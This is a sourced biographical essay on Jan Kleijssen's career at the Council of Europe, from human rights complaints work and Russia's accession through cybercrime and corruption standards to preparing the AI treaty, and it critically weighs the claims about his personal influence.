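# Jan Kleijssen: a career at the Council of Europe, from human rights lawyer to the AI treaty

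## From human rights lawyer to the Secretary General's office, 1983–2006

Jan Kleijssen is a Dutch lawyer who spent forty years at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. From 2011 until February 2023 he directed its work on information society and crime, with about 200 staff according to RegHorizon's short biography, *Jan Kleijssen*. His staff served the committees that prepared and began negotiating the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence. He came to that subject after nearly three decades in other parts of the organisation.

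### The Council of Europe and its treaties

Ten West European states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to protect democracy, human rights and the rule of law. It now has 46 members, including all 27 states of the European Union. People often confuse the two organisations, partly because they share a flag, which the Council of Europe devised and the EU later adopted. EU institutions can pass laws that apply directly in every member state, whereas governments at the Council of Europe agree on a text and each state then decides whether to accept it.

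The founding governments chose this weakness in negotiations over the winter of 1948–49, which Huber describes in *The Council of Europe (1989-1999)*, a history sponsored by three member governments. France, Italy and the Benelux countries wanted an institution with authority over national governments, while the United Kingdom and the Scandinavian countries would accept only cooperation between states. They settled on an advisory assembly and a committee of governments that would make the decisions. In Huber's account, the compromise made the organisation politically irrelevant, as governments put their ambitions into what became the EU. In the 1960s Charles de Gaulle mocked it as a "sleeping beauty" on the Rhine.

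The Committee of Ministers represents the governments, with one seat for each member state. Foreign ministers hold the seats, but their deputies, ambassadors based in Strasbourg, do most of the work. The Parliamentary Assembly consists of members of national parliaments. It debates, gives opinions on new members and draft treaties, and elects both the Secretary General and the judges of the European Court of Human Rights. The Court rules on complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, the organisation's best-known treaty. A permanent staff, the Secretariat, works for all these bodies under the Secretary General.

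To draft a Council of Europe treaty, or convention, the Committee of Ministers sets up a committee of government experts with a mandate that sets its subject and deadline. The experts negotiate article by article, usually on drafts prepared by the Secretariat or the chair, and observers from other states and civil society may comment. Once the experts have a text, the Committee of Ministers normally asks the Assembly for an opinion. The Assembly can propose changes, which the governments are free to ignore. The Committee of Ministers then adopts the convention by two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members, and opens it for signature.

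Adopting a convention does not bind any state. A state that signs declares its intention to join, but it takes on the obligations only when it ratifies, usually after its parliament has approved. The convention enters into force once the number of states specified in its text have ratified it. Years can pass between these steps, and some states sign but never ratify. The conventions on data protection and cybercrime followed this process, as did the AI Convention of 2024. Non-members can often take part too. Huber counted 47 signatories to the European Cultural Convention in 1999, six of them outside the organisation. When governments want a common standard without a treaty, the Committee of Ministers can adopt a recommendation, which is not binding and needs no ratification.

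As an official of the Secretariat, Kleijssen had no vote in any of this. Such an official can suggest experts, draft articles, advise a chair on procedure and look for wording that two delegations will both accept, but he cannot adopt a text, amend it on his own authority or stop it. He owes his duty to the organisation, not to his own government. He can still have influence, because a committee short of time tends to argue about the draft in front of it. But officials draft for other people and their names seldom appear on the result, so claims about what a particular official achieved are hard to confirm or refute.

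### Complaints lawyer, 1983–1987

Kleijssen took a law degree at Utrecht in 1981 and a master's in international affairs at Carleton University in Ottawa in 1982. According to his official Council of Europe biography, *Director Jan Kleijssen*, he then did military service as a sub-lieutenant in the Dutch navy and joined the organisation in 1983 as a lawyer with the European Commission of Human Rights.

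That Commission no longer exists and had no connection with the EU's European Commission. Individuals could not take a case to the Court themselves. They had to complain to the Commission, and could do so only if the state concerned had accepted the right of individual petition, which was then optional. The Commission first decided whether the complaint was admissible. Applicants had to have tried every effective domestic remedy and applied within six months of the final domestic decision. The complaint also had to concern a right in the Convention and have some apparent substance. Most applications failed at this stage.

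When the Commission accepted an application, it established the facts and tried to arrange a settlement between the applicant and the government. If they did not settle, it wrote a report giving its opinion on whether the state had broken the Convention. The Commission or a state concerned then had three months to refer the case to the Court, provided the accused state had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. If neither did, the Committee of Ministers, made up of representatives of the member governments, including the accused one, decided the case. In 1998, Protocol No. 11 replaced this two-tier system with a full-time Court open to individuals.

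The Commission's members worked part-time and relied on staff lawyers to go through the applications and prepare the files. The work taught Kleijssen, then in his mid-twenties, how governments defend themselves when accused of breaking a treaty. Between 1983 and 1987 he also wrote five or six contributions a year on the Commission's case-law for the *Nederlands Juristenblad*, a Dutch law journal, according to the publication list in the Council of Europe's *Short Biography Jan Kleijssen*.

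### Secretary to the Political Affairs Committee, 1990–1999

In 1987 Kleijssen moved to the Secretariat of the Parliamentary Assembly, and from 1990 to 1999 he was Secretary to its Political Affairs Committee. When he took that post, the communist governments of central and eastern Europe had just fallen and their successors wanted to join the Council. By Huber's count, membership rose from 23 states to 41 within the decade. No applicant could join until the Assembly had given its opinion, and the Political Affairs Committee prepared the main report.

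Russia was the hardest case. Its foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, applied to join in a letter of 6 May 1992, which Tarschys (1996), then Secretary General, quoted in *Memorandum by Daniel Tarschys on the accession of the Russian Federation*. In June the Committee of Ministers asked the Assembly for its opinion. Three parliamentarians served as rapporteurs, the members who investigate a question and are responsible for the report: Ernst Mühlemann for the Political Affairs Committee, Rudolf Bindig for the Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights, and David Atkinson, a British Conservative who chaired the committee on relations with non-member states.

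In autumn 1994, four lawyers from the Court and from Kleijssen's former employer, the Commission of Human Rights, reported on the Russian legal order. Atkinson called their findings "damning" in a House of Commons debate (Hansard, 1996), and the British government said in a written answer that it saw no reason to dispute them (Hansard, 1996). After Russian troops attacked Chechnya, the Assembly suspended Russia's membership procedure on 2 February 1995. In *Russia's request for membership in the light of the situation in Chechnya* (1995), it accepted that the conflict was Russia's internal affair but held that Moscow's methods violated its international obligations. In a separate order under the same title (1995), it instructed the committees to follow events and report back.

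The rapporteurs spent the following months meeting the Russian authorities and, in Grozny, representatives of the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev. The two sides signed a peace agreement on 30 July. In September, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe passed a resolution reopening the procedure on the ground that Russia was now looking for a political solution. In the resolution, it also called the agreement fragile and expected that violations might continue.

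After the Russian parliamentary elections of December 1995, the Political Affairs Committee met in Zurich and recommended admitting Russia. Its draft opinion contained 20 commitments for Russia to carry out. Some of these can be traced to Atkinson, who told the Commons that the draft covered eight of the ten conditions he had regarded as essential, among them ratification of the European convention against torture, a law on alternative military service and the withdrawal of the Russian 14th Army from Moldova.

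The Assembly debated the draft on 25 January 1996, and members spoke with unusual frankness (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 1996). Jean Briane, a French member, said that Russia did not objectively meet the conditions and regretted that the organisation had no probationary membership, but said he would vote in favour. Thoresen, a Norwegian member, said that a court examining the same facts might well have refused Russia, but the Assembly was a political body. Lord Finsberg, who had chaired the Zurich meeting, said that admission would be worth the risk if a single citizen in Astrakhan could bring a case to Strasbourg. Vladimir Zhirinovsky, the Russian ultranationalist, told members that a rejection would be a gift to his presidential campaign, which probably strengthened the case for admission.

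Western governments and the Kremlin had both lobbied hard for Russia's admission, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Criticized but Admitted to Council of Europe*. The opinion needed two-thirds of the votes cast and passed by 164 to 35, with 15 abstentions.

The debate produced Opinion 193, *Russia's request for membership of the Council of Europe* (1996), which was tougher than the committee's draft. Amendments had raised the number of commitments to 25. Russia was to ratify the European Convention on Human Rights within a year and the protocol abolishing the peacetime death penalty within three, and to suspend executions from the day it joined. The added commitments included respecting humanitarian law in conflicts on Russia's own territory and renouncing the idea that its neighbours formed a "near abroad" under special Russian influence.

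The Council of Europe's Statute admits states that are "able and willing" to respect human rights and the rule of law, and the committee had declared Russia to be both. The Assembly changed this to say that Russia was clearly willing and "will be able in the near future", so it recommended admitting Russia even though, by the Assembly's own wording, the country did not yet qualify.

The decision still lay with the governments. Britain accepted the recommendation, though its minister Baroness Chalker complained about the Assembly's growing list of conditions for new members (Hansard, 1996). Russia became the 39th member on 28 February 1996, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Joins Council of Europe* (1996). The governments could have refused, as they showed that June when they postponed Croatia's entry despite a favourable opinion from the Assembly, reported by the Croatian news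 agency Hina (1996). According to The Independent, they had never before gone against such a vote. The Committee of Ministers expelled Russia in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Agence Europe's *Russian trajectory in Council of Europe, from membership to confrontation and exclusion* traced the path to expulsion from Mikhail Gorbachev's visit to Strasbourg in 1989.

### What the committee's secretary did

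In such a procedure, the secretary plans the committee's meetings, arranges the rapporteurs' visits and appointments, helps them draft their findings, and advises the chair on amendments and disputes over the rules. The Russian application required this work for almost four years, including eight months when the procedure was formally suspended but the committees still had to follow events. After the vote, Vladimir Lukin, speaking for the Russian parliament, thanked the Secretariat for its long work on the accession, without naming any official.

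This was advisory work, which leaves few traces, and Kleijssen did not do it alone. Despina Chatzivassiliou's *Curriculum Vitae* lists her as co-secretary of the same committee in 1994 and 1995, the years of the suspension and the resumption. When she later appeared before French parliamentarians as head of the committee's secretariat, the chair of their delegation introduced her as someone who had advised several Presidents of the Assembly and committee chairs, according to minutes of the Assemblée nationale.

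Leiden University's profile *Jan Kleijssen* says he played "a major role in the accession procedure for new member states". The same phrase appears in a Swiss Cyber Storm conference biography, which suggests that the two share a source and so don't independently confirm the claim. The two biographies on the Council of Europe's own site give his post and dates but don't make the claim. Opinion 193 identifies the committees and their rapporteurs. The Parliamentary Assembly's catalogue entry for Bindig's 1995 opinion on the Russian procedure likewise has fields for the rapporteur and committee, but none for staff.

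The record therefore shows that Kleijssen held a central post throughout the enlargement. After nine years as secretary, while rapporteurs and chairs came and went, he would have known the procedure better than most of them. The record does not connect him with any particular condition, compromise or recommendation. His interest in what happened after accession is better documented. In 1997 he published an article in the Dutch human rights journal *NJCM-Bulletin* on how the Council of Europe monitored its members' obligations.

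### The Private Office and the Assembly President, 1999–2006

From 1999 to 2004 Kleijssen was Director of the Private Office of the Secretary General, the Austrian politician Walter Schwimmer. This small staff prepares the Secretary General's meetings and travel, filters what reaches his desk, and passes his wishes on to the departments. The post brought Kleijssen closer to political decisions than a committee secretary usually gets, though the Secretary General depends on the Committee of Ministers for his budget and for any reform that needs the governments' consent.

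The Leiden profile describes him as "responsible for major reforms, political initiatives and crisis management" in these years, and RegHorizon and Swiss Cyber Storm use almost identical words. The claim is plausible as a description of his duties, since a director of the Private Office would routinely have dealt with such matters. But none of the three sources names a specific reform, initiative or crisis, so readers cannot verify it as a claim of personal achievement. A chapter he published in October 2004, on the Council of Europe and conflict prevention, indicates one subject he was working on at the time, but the title alone does not link him to a particular crisis.

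He then returned to the Assembly, where he was a Director and Special Advisor to its President until 2006. His biographies do not name the President. Peter Schieder, an Austrian Social Democrat, held the office until January 2005, when René van der Linden, a Dutch Christian Democrat, succeeded him. Van der Linden was President for most of Kleijssen's time in the post. By 2006 Kleijssen had worked for the organisation's complaints body, its parliamentarians and its Secretary General, but he had not yet run a department that drafted conventions.

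## Human rights standards, cybercrime and corruption, 2006–2018

In 2006 Kleijssen became Director of Standard-setting in the Directorate General of Human Rights, where his staff organised committees that drafted conventions and recommendations. In 2011 he took over the Directorate of Information Society and Action against Crime, which worked on freedom of expression, data protection, internet governance, cybercrime, terrorism, corruption, money laundering, criminal law and prisons. He therefore oversaw both the officials who helped governments obtain people's data and those who helped protect it.

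### The Istanbul Convention

The best-known treaty from his years in standard-setting is the Istanbul Convention, which obliges states to prevent violence against women and domestic violence, protect victims and prosecute offenders. In a press release welcoming him to its advisory board, ALLAI (2023), a Dutch organisation concerned with responsible AI, wrote that he "was responsible" for establishing the convention.

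A Council of Europe task force recommended a convention on violence against women, and at around the same time the member states' justice ministers began discussing better protection from domestic violence, according to humanrights.ch's *Working towards a convention on preventing and combating violence against women*. The Committee of Ministers set up a drafting committee in December 2008. Kleijssen opened its first meeting the following spring, according to the Council of Europe minutes, and gave speeches at the start of at least two more. At the fifth meeting, he told delegates that the negotiations were entering a crucial phase (Council of Europe minutes, 2010).

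Government delegates agreed on the text in December 2010 under two co-chairs, Dubravka Šimonović of the Croatian foreign ministry and the French judge Eric Ruelle. Carlo Chiaromonte was the committee's secretary. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 8th Meeting* (2011) shows that the co-chairs took an indicative vote whenever delegations disagreed. If a government could not accept a provision, the delegates often let it opt out rather than weaken the obligation for everyone. Germany proposed this for the article on residence permits for victims, and the delegates agreed, after the EU's representative had opposed any change to the article's wording. The committee approved the draft by consensus, with Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom abstaining. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 7 April 2011, and it entered into force in August 2014, according to the Council of Europe's *Historical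 background*.

Kleijssen was a senior official in the department that supported the negotiations, so he was administratively responsible for the convention. ALLAI's wording suggests a larger role, but according to the documents, the delegates wrote the text.

### Standards, monitoring and co-operation

The Directorate drafted standards, monitored whether states kept to them, and helped states put them into practice. One of its standards is the MEDICRIME Convention, opened for signature in October 2011. States that ratify it must make it a crime to manufacture or supply counterfeit medicines and medical devices, or to falsify the documents that go with them. The convention is meant to protect patients, whereas trademark law, which already covered some of this conduct, protects brand owners. Kleijssen and Susanne Keitel wrote a 2014 article about the convention, listed in the Council of Europe's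 *Jan Kleijssen Director*. In *Justice and beyond*, a 2021 interview with the prisons and justice magazine Justice Trends, he said the pandemic had made MEDICRIME more relevant because people needed to know that their vaccines were genuine.

The European Prison Rules were first adopted in 1973 and last revised in 2020, when the Committee of Ministers changed the provisions on women, foreign prisoners and solitary confinement. They are a recommendation rather than a treaty, but Kleijssen told Justice Trends that many states had made them binding domestically, and that some prison administrations award a prize to the prison that follows them best.

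Bodies such as the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO) do the monitoring. Experts from other member states visit a country and write a report with recommendations, which GRECO's members adopt in plenary. GRECO later checks whether the country has carried them out. It can't fine anyone, so it relies on publicity and pressure from other governments. By Kleijssen's count, it had 50 members in 2021: the 47 states then in the Council of Europe, plus Belarus, Kazakhstan and the United States. Kleijssen's Directorate provided GRECO's staff, and ALLAI credits him with responsibility for its work too, but the member states control the evaluations.

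He used this position to criticise his own country. GRECO had reported on the Dutch parliament in 2013 and asked for a code of conduct and better supervision of its members. His Leiden University profile lists a December 2018 interview with the public broadcaster NOS, under a headline in favour of outside monitoring of members' gifts, expenses and second jobs. In November 2020 he appeared on the investigative television programme Zembla to discuss members' outside activities. The lower house introduced an independent integrity board in 2021. GRECO and Dutch critics had pressed for such supervision for years, so it is hard to say how much the interviews contributed.

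Co-operation consists mainly of training and advice on legislation. Kleijssen told Justice Trends that in 2020 the Council of Europe had been active with the Cybercrime Convention in more than 130 countries, twice as many as had ratified it. In autumn 2026, 150 judges and prosecutors from northern Italy attended a three-day course in Milan on electronic evidence, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*.

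### Why evidence in the cloud is hard to obtain

The Cybercrime Convention, which opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, requires states to outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud. It also requires them to help one another with investigations and to give their police the power to preserve and obtain electronic evidence. These powers apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence, including murder and drug trafficking.

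When evidence is abroad, police traditionally ask for mutual legal assistance. A prosecutor sends a request to a central authority, usually in the justice ministry, which forwards it to its counterpart in the other country. Officials there check the request against their own law, obtain a court order if they need one, serve it on the company holding the data and send the answer back by the same route. In the 2022 Tech for Good interview *Human Rights In The Age Of AI*, Kleijssen said this takes six months, which he called "ridiculously long". He said that by the time the request arrives, the evidence has gone to another country or no longer exists.

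He had set out the legal side of the problem five years earlier with Pierluigi Perri, a researcher at the University of Milan who advised the Council of Europe on cybercrime. *Cybercrime, Evidence and Territoriality* (Kleijssen and Perri, 2017) drew mainly on the findings of the Cloud Evidence Group, which the convention's parties had set up in December 2014. The chapter is therefore better read as an explanation of that group's position than as independent research.

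Kleijssen and Perri started from the Lotus case of 1927. After the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice found for Turkey and laid down two principles. A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, for example under a treaty. But within its own territory, it may apply its law to events abroad unless a rule of international law forbids it. A state can therefore prosecute a hacker who attacked its citizens from another country, but it needs permission to send its police there to seize the hacker's server.

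This distinction depends on the police knowing where the server is. A cloud provider may have its headquarters in one country, apply the law of a second and store the data in a third. It may also copy the data to several countries or move it between them. Investigators then do not know which state to ask, a problem Kleijssen and Perri called "loss of location". The Cybercrime Convention allows some direct access to data across borders, but only where police know that the data is in another party's territory. If the location of the data decided which law applied, a provider could keep moving it to prevent access.

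Courts had begun to disagree about whether a state could compel a company to hand over data stored abroad. In December 2015 the Belgian Court of Cassation held that Yahoo had to comply with a Belgian request because it was active in Belgium, wherever its servers were. In July 2016 an American appeals court held that the US government could not compel Microsoft to hand over emails stored outside the United States. Congress changed the American law in 2018.

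Some scholars wanted to abandon territory as the test and ask whether a state had a substantial connection to the case and a legitimate interest in it. Kleijssen and Perri thought this change, if possible at all, would take too long because governments would not want to give up the existing principles. They looked for solutions compatible with Lotus.

Their main proposal depended on what kind of data the police wanted. Subscriber information identifies the person behind an account, traffic data shows when and with whom that person communicated, and content data is the message itself. Investigators most often need subscriber information, which the chapter treats as the least sensitive, so Kleijssen and Perri favoured lighter rules for obtaining it. They also supported a reading of the convention under which a state could order any provider offering services on its territory to produce subscriber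 information, even if the data was stored elsewhere. Legally this would be a domestic order, so the police would not need another government's help. However, a company with no office in the country could still ignore the order.

In practice, police were already going directly to the companies. Parties to the convention other than the United States sent more than 100,000 requests a year to Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo, which disclosed data in about 60% of cases. American law allowed the companies to do this voluntarily, but they could change their policies at any time and often told the customer about the request. Some countries' courts would not accept the evidence. European providers generally refused such requests from abroad.

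### The Second Additional Protocol

The parties agreed in June 2017 to negotiate a protocol that would give direct requests a firmer legal basis. They expected to finish by December 2019, but the Committee of Ministers adopted it only on 17 November 2021. Under the protocol, an authority in one state can send an order for subscriber information directly to a provider in another. If the provider refuses or does not answer within 30 days, the authority can ask the provider's government to enforce the order. Authorities can also ask the companies that register domain names who owns a website. They must still request traffic data through the other government, though by a faster procedure. The protocol has separate rules for emergencies.

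Governments were already routinely asking companies directly for subscriber information before the protocol. Kleijssen and Perri counted 100,000 such requests a year. The magazine Tech for Good's description of the change is therefore misleading, because it says governments could approach companies directly only in emergencies, such as after the Charlie Hebdo attack, when Microsoft helped identify the perpetrators. The protocol gives direct requests for subscriber information a basis in treaty law, but it doesn't let police routinely demand the contents of emails from a foreign company.

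Civil rights groups had already objected to states searching computers abroad on their own authority. Kleijssen and Perri argued for a common framework with safeguards, citing these groups' opposition to an American rule change allowing remote searches where a suspect had concealed a computer's location, and to the British Investigatory Powers Act of 2016. But when the parties drafted such a framework, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and European Digital Rights, which campaign for online privacy, opposed important parts of it. They objected that foreign police could obtain subscriber information without the approval of a judge in the provider's country. They also disputed that this information is relatively harmless, because anonymous critics and journalists' sources need to keep their names and addresses secret.

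The protocol addresses some of these concerns. Its rules on personal data limit how authorities may use the data they receive and how long they may keep it, and require oversight and a remedy for people whose rights the authorities violate. A state can require notice of orders sent to its providers and can stop a disclosure. It can also require that a prosecutor, judge or other independent authority issue or supervise the orders, or it can opt out of direct requests for subscriber information. Most of these protections against improper orders are optional, so a user's protection will depend partly on the choices of the state where the provider is located.

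The rules on personal data build on another Council of Europe treaty, Convention 108 of 1981, the first binding international agreement on data protection. It requires, among other things, that organisations collect personal data lawfully, use it for specified purposes and let people see what is held about them. In 2017, 40 of the 49 parties to the Cybercrime Convention were also parties to Convention 108. But Kleijssen and Perri pointed out that Convention 108 did not specifically address a company in one country handing data to the police of another. Governments were then modernising the treaty, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the amending protocol in May 2018.

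No one can yet say how well the cybercrime protocol's safeguards work. By April 2026, 52 states had signed the protocol but only four had ratified it, one short of the five needed for it to enter into force. The Council of Europe's third consultation on the protocol with civil society groups and service providers, held in June 2026, covered how to apply the safeguards.

### Is it still the only cybercrime treaty?

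Kleijssen told Justice Trends in 2021 that there was "only one treaty in the world on cybercrime". This was too broad even then, because the Arab League had adopted a regional convention in 2010. The UN General Assembly has since adopted another cybercrime treaty, on 24 December 2024, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office.

Kleijssen and Perri thought a UN solution unlikely. They wrote that UN members disagreed on whether they needed a treaty and what it should contain, and that its proponents seemed to want more control over online content. The UN has since adopted a convention, but the concern about content remains. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian proposal to add offences involving extremism and historical content, and a Chinese proposal to criminalise the deliberate spread of false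 information with AI.

The UN convention is not yet in force. Propp (2026) reported on 4 December, in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, that it has 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. The Council of Europe's convention gained its 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). It remains the only cybercrime treaty in force with members from every region.

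### The protocol on foreign terrorist fighters

Kleijssen also told Justice Trends that the Council of Europe held the record for the fastest treaty negotiation. He said that after the attacks on Charlie Hebdo and the Bataclan, it had negotiated a binding protocol on foreign terrorist fighters in seven weeks. The protocol requires states to criminalise travelling abroad for terrorism, paying for or organising such travel, receiving terrorist training and taking part in a terrorist group.

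Seven weeks is about right for the drafting alone. The drafting committee first met on 23 February 2015, and its parent committee approved the text at a meeting that ended on 10 April, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2015). But the Bataclan attack was on 13 November 2015, six months after the Committee of Ministers adopted the protocol and three weeks after it opened for signature in Riga.

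The timing fits the Charlie Hebdo attack of 7 January 2015 better, because the Committee of Ministers ordered the drafting two weeks later. Agence Europe's *PACE reservations on draft additional protocol to terrorism prevention convention* (2015) also described the protocol as negotiated in the aftermath of the January attacks. But the Council of Europe's counter-terrorism committee had already proposed the protocol in November 2014, in response to a UN Security Council resolution that September.

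That resolution also helps explain the speed. It had already set out what states had to criminalise, and the Council of Europe could add the new offences to its 2005 terrorism convention. Delegates still had trouble with the offence of "being recruited", which was considered too passive to punish under some legal systems. They replaced it with participation in a group's activities, as *The Additional Protocol to the Council of Europe Convention* explains. The protocol entered into force in July 2017. Its speed is a poor guide to how quickly governments could agree on a subject without such groundwork, and Kleijssen himself said that an AI treaty might take longer.

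### Internet governance and wider duties

Kleijssen wrote regularly about his Directorate's subjects. His articles on the internet include "Protecting Internet freedom – A pressing challenge" (2012) and "A Magna Carta for the Internet?" (2014), and in the title of a 2015 article he asked whether freedom of expression needed a definition. From 2018 he was also the Council of Europe's internet governance coordinator, representing it in discussions among governments, companies and campaigners about how to run the internet.

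The Council of Europe had meanwhile set up a formal partnership with technology companies and their associations. According to Kleijssen's Leiden profile, this happened "on his initiative". He may well have suggested it, but the Committee of Ministers had already called for a platform between governments and major internet companies in its internet governance strategy for 2016–2019. The partnership let companies contribute to the organisation's work but gave them no vote on its standards. Some of the large technology firms involved also received police requests for data, so they had a direct interest in the rules the Directorate was helping to write.

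Between 2015 and 2020 he chaired the Disciplinary Board, which considers alleged misconduct by Council of Europe staff. In May 2018, after the foreign ministers met in Elsinore, the Secretary General put him in charge of preparing proposals for the organisation's future. According to Kleijssen's official Council of Europe biography, these served as a basis for the next ministerial session, in Helsinki in May 2019.

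The organisation was then in a crisis over Russia, whose accession Kleijssen had worked on in the 1990s. The Parliamentary Assembly had suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and Russia had stopped paying its contribution in 2017. The ministers declared in Helsinki that all member states should be able to take part equally in the Committee of Ministers and the Assembly, and the Russian parliamentarians returned the following month. His biographies do not say which of the Helsinki decisions came from his proposals.

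## Preparing the AI treaty, 2019–2023

The Council of Europe and Finland, which then chaired the Committee of Ministers, held a conference on artificial intelligence in Helsinki on 26 and 27 February 2019, three months before the ministerial session there. In his closing remarks, *Governing the Game Changer* (2019), Kleijssen said that AI could protect and promote human rights if people designed and used it responsibly. The conference concluded that the organisation should keep developing non-binding recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct for particular sectors, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

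According to Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs*, Kleijssen was soon speaking of stronger action, saying that 47 governments had agreed in May to start work. In June he told another meeting that the Council of Europe had a new mandate to establish a legal instrument on AI, according to Digital Watch's *Emerging technologies and human rights* (2019). If that summary is accurate, he spoke too early, because the governments had still not decided to negotiate a treaty when the Committee of Ministers created CAHAI on 11 September 2019. The Committee gave CAHAI two years to examine whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain.

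### CAHAI and the feasibility study

Only the member states could take decisions in CAHAI (Hoxtell, 2025, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*). The United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See attended as observers, and Israel joined at its own request. Companies, academics and campaigners could speak, submit texts and sit in the working groups. Gregor Strojin, a Slovenian lawyer, chaired the committee.

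About 150 people attended the committee's online meeting of 6–8 July 2020. Afterwards Kleijssen told Politico's AI newsletter that there was "overwhelming agreement — but not yet consensus" on the need for binding rules, as quoted in the Global Government Forum's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020). According to the same article, all 47 member states would have to approve a treaty. The Council of Europe's voting rules do not require this, but a treaty that many governments disliked would have attracted few ratifications. Strojin said the difficulty was proposing "solutions that will be acceptable to the member states".

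One working group spent the autumn drafting the feasibility study. Its members included Eleftherios Chelioudakis of the Greek digital rights organisation Homo Digitalis, who helped write it for four months, according to Homo Digitalis (2020). CAHAI adopted the study on 17 December 2020. Kleijssen told Justice Trends that the member states had approved it unanimously. The Council of Europe's announcement, *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020), mentions in-depth discussions but no vote.

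In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI concluded that existing law applied to AI but left gaps. Human rights treaties state rights in general terms, so a judge might not read the right to a fair trial as a right to examine evidence produced by an AI system. No treaty expressly required human oversight, technical robustness or an explanation of automated decisions wherever they mattered. Individuals could go to court over a breach of their own rights but had few means of challenging harm to elections or democratic institutions.

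The modernised data protection convention, for example, protects people against decisions made solely by a machine, but a government might escape this rule by having an official glance at the result. It also covers only personal data, although systems that use other data can harm people too. Discrimination law lists protected characteristics such as sex and ethnicity, but an AI system may sort people into new groups that match none of these and treat some of the groups unfairly.

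CAHAI compared several ways to fill the gaps. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would affirm new rights in the strongest form, but it could not set detailed requirements and would bring more cases to an overburdened court. Governments could amend the data protection or cybercrime convention and use the enforcement networks those treaties already had, but each covered only part of the subject. A new convention could cover all of it, but too rigid a text might lead states to refuse to join, or hinder useful research in those that did.

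A framework convention offered a way round this. States would agree on broad principles, choose how to carry them out, and perhaps add detailed protocols later. But people could not normally rely on such a treaty in court until their own parliament had passed legislation.

CAHAI expected a combination of binding and non-binding instruments. It said that the binding one could be either a convention or a framework convention, and asked the Committee of Ministers for permission to work out the contents. This was more cautious than Hoxtell's account, which said that CAHAI had made the case for a binding framework convention. The Parliamentary Assembly had gone further than the committee in October 2020, when it recommended that governments support a binding instrument.

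### What CAHAI proposed in 2021

Between March and May 2021, CAHAI consulted governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. By Hoxtell's account, most respondents supported binding rules but disagreed about whether to regulate companies directly and how strong enforcement should be. A minority, mainly from business and the technical community, feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation or go out of date. Some preferred rules for individual sectors, and some thought self-regulation could replace a treaty.

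A second working group drafted the legal proposals. It had up to 20 experts named by governments, plus any observers who wanted to contribute, according to its Council of Europe terms of reference. CAHAI adopted the proposals at its last meeting, which ended on 2 December 2021.

This time the committee chose a binding treaty. In the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021), it proposed rules for the development, design and application of AI by public bodies and private companies. Every system would undergo an initial review, followed by a fuller impact assessment if the review found clear signs of risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The review and assessment would place the system in a risk class, such as low, high or unacceptable, which would determine the obligations that applied to it. Kleijssen had explained to Justice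 Trends that an algorithm that suggests songs has little effect on anyone's rights, but one that decides a job application or a court case may have a large effect.

States would be able to ban or suspend uses of AI that posed an unacceptable risk. CAHAI singled out biometric systems that lead to mass surveillance, and social scoring that determines access to essential services. A government would first have to show on objective grounds that no other measure could reduce the risk as effectively. It would then have to review the ban and lift it if the risk fell.

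CAHAI proposed that people affected by an automated decision should have the right to know that AI had played a part in it and to challenge it before a national authority. They could also ask to deal with a human. For public authorities, CAHAI added a right to human review, subject to exceptions, and concentrated on policing, the courts and public administration. It wanted states to consider setting up independent supervisory authorities and to protect whistle-blowers. National defence lay outside the Council of Europe's competence, and CAHAI left national security for the negotiators to settle.

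### The start of negotiations

CAI replaced CAHAI in January 2022 and held its first plenary meeting in Rome on 4–6 April, according to the Council of Europe (2024). Kleijssen told Tech for Good that governments would now discuss "every word and every comma", because much of the text would bind them.

The talks made little progress that year. The European Union was still working on its AI Act, and the European Commission did not want treaty obligations that might conflict with it. Officials told Hoxtell that the Commission deliberately slowed the talks until the EU's member states gave it a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiations began only in spring 2023.

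Kleijssen left in February 2023, the month CAI published a revised "zero draft", a text for governments to start negotiating from. Four months later, in a lecture at Leiden, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), he described the planned convention, which set out general principles including equality, privacy, transparency, accountability and oversight. He thought the negotiators would probably add human rights impact assessments, national supervisory authorities and arrangements for testing new systems under a regulator's supervision. They had not yet settled how far the treaty would cover private companies.

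### Was Kleijssen the "driving force"?

ALLAI called Kleijssen "the driving force behind the AI-treaty" in the same press release in which it credited him with the Istanbul Convention. He more modestly told Justice Trends that he was responsible for organising and managing CAHAI because his Directorate supplied the committee's secretariat. In his Leiden lecture, he said he had "pushed hard" for the Council of Europe to take up AI governance.

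ALLAI knew the process well but was not impartial. Its president, Catelijne Muller, wrote an expert report for CAHAI on AI's effects on human rights, described in ALLAI's *The Council of Europe report*, and ALLAI was an official observer at the negotiations. It was also announcing Kleijssen as a new colleague. Hans Franken, a former Dutch member of the Parliamentary Assembly, praised Kleijssen's drafting after the Leiden lecture, but the two had worked together between 2010 and 2015, before either AI committee existed.

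Other accounts credit others too. Homo Digitalis described its own member's part in writing the feasibility study. Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved in the negotiations, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated them. Kleijssen probably had the most influence before the negotiations, when someone had to persuade governments to take up the subject and then keep a large committee to a two-year deadline. He was well placed to do both. But the Finnish government and the Assembly were also promoting work on AI, and no participant unconnected to him has described what difference his efforts made.

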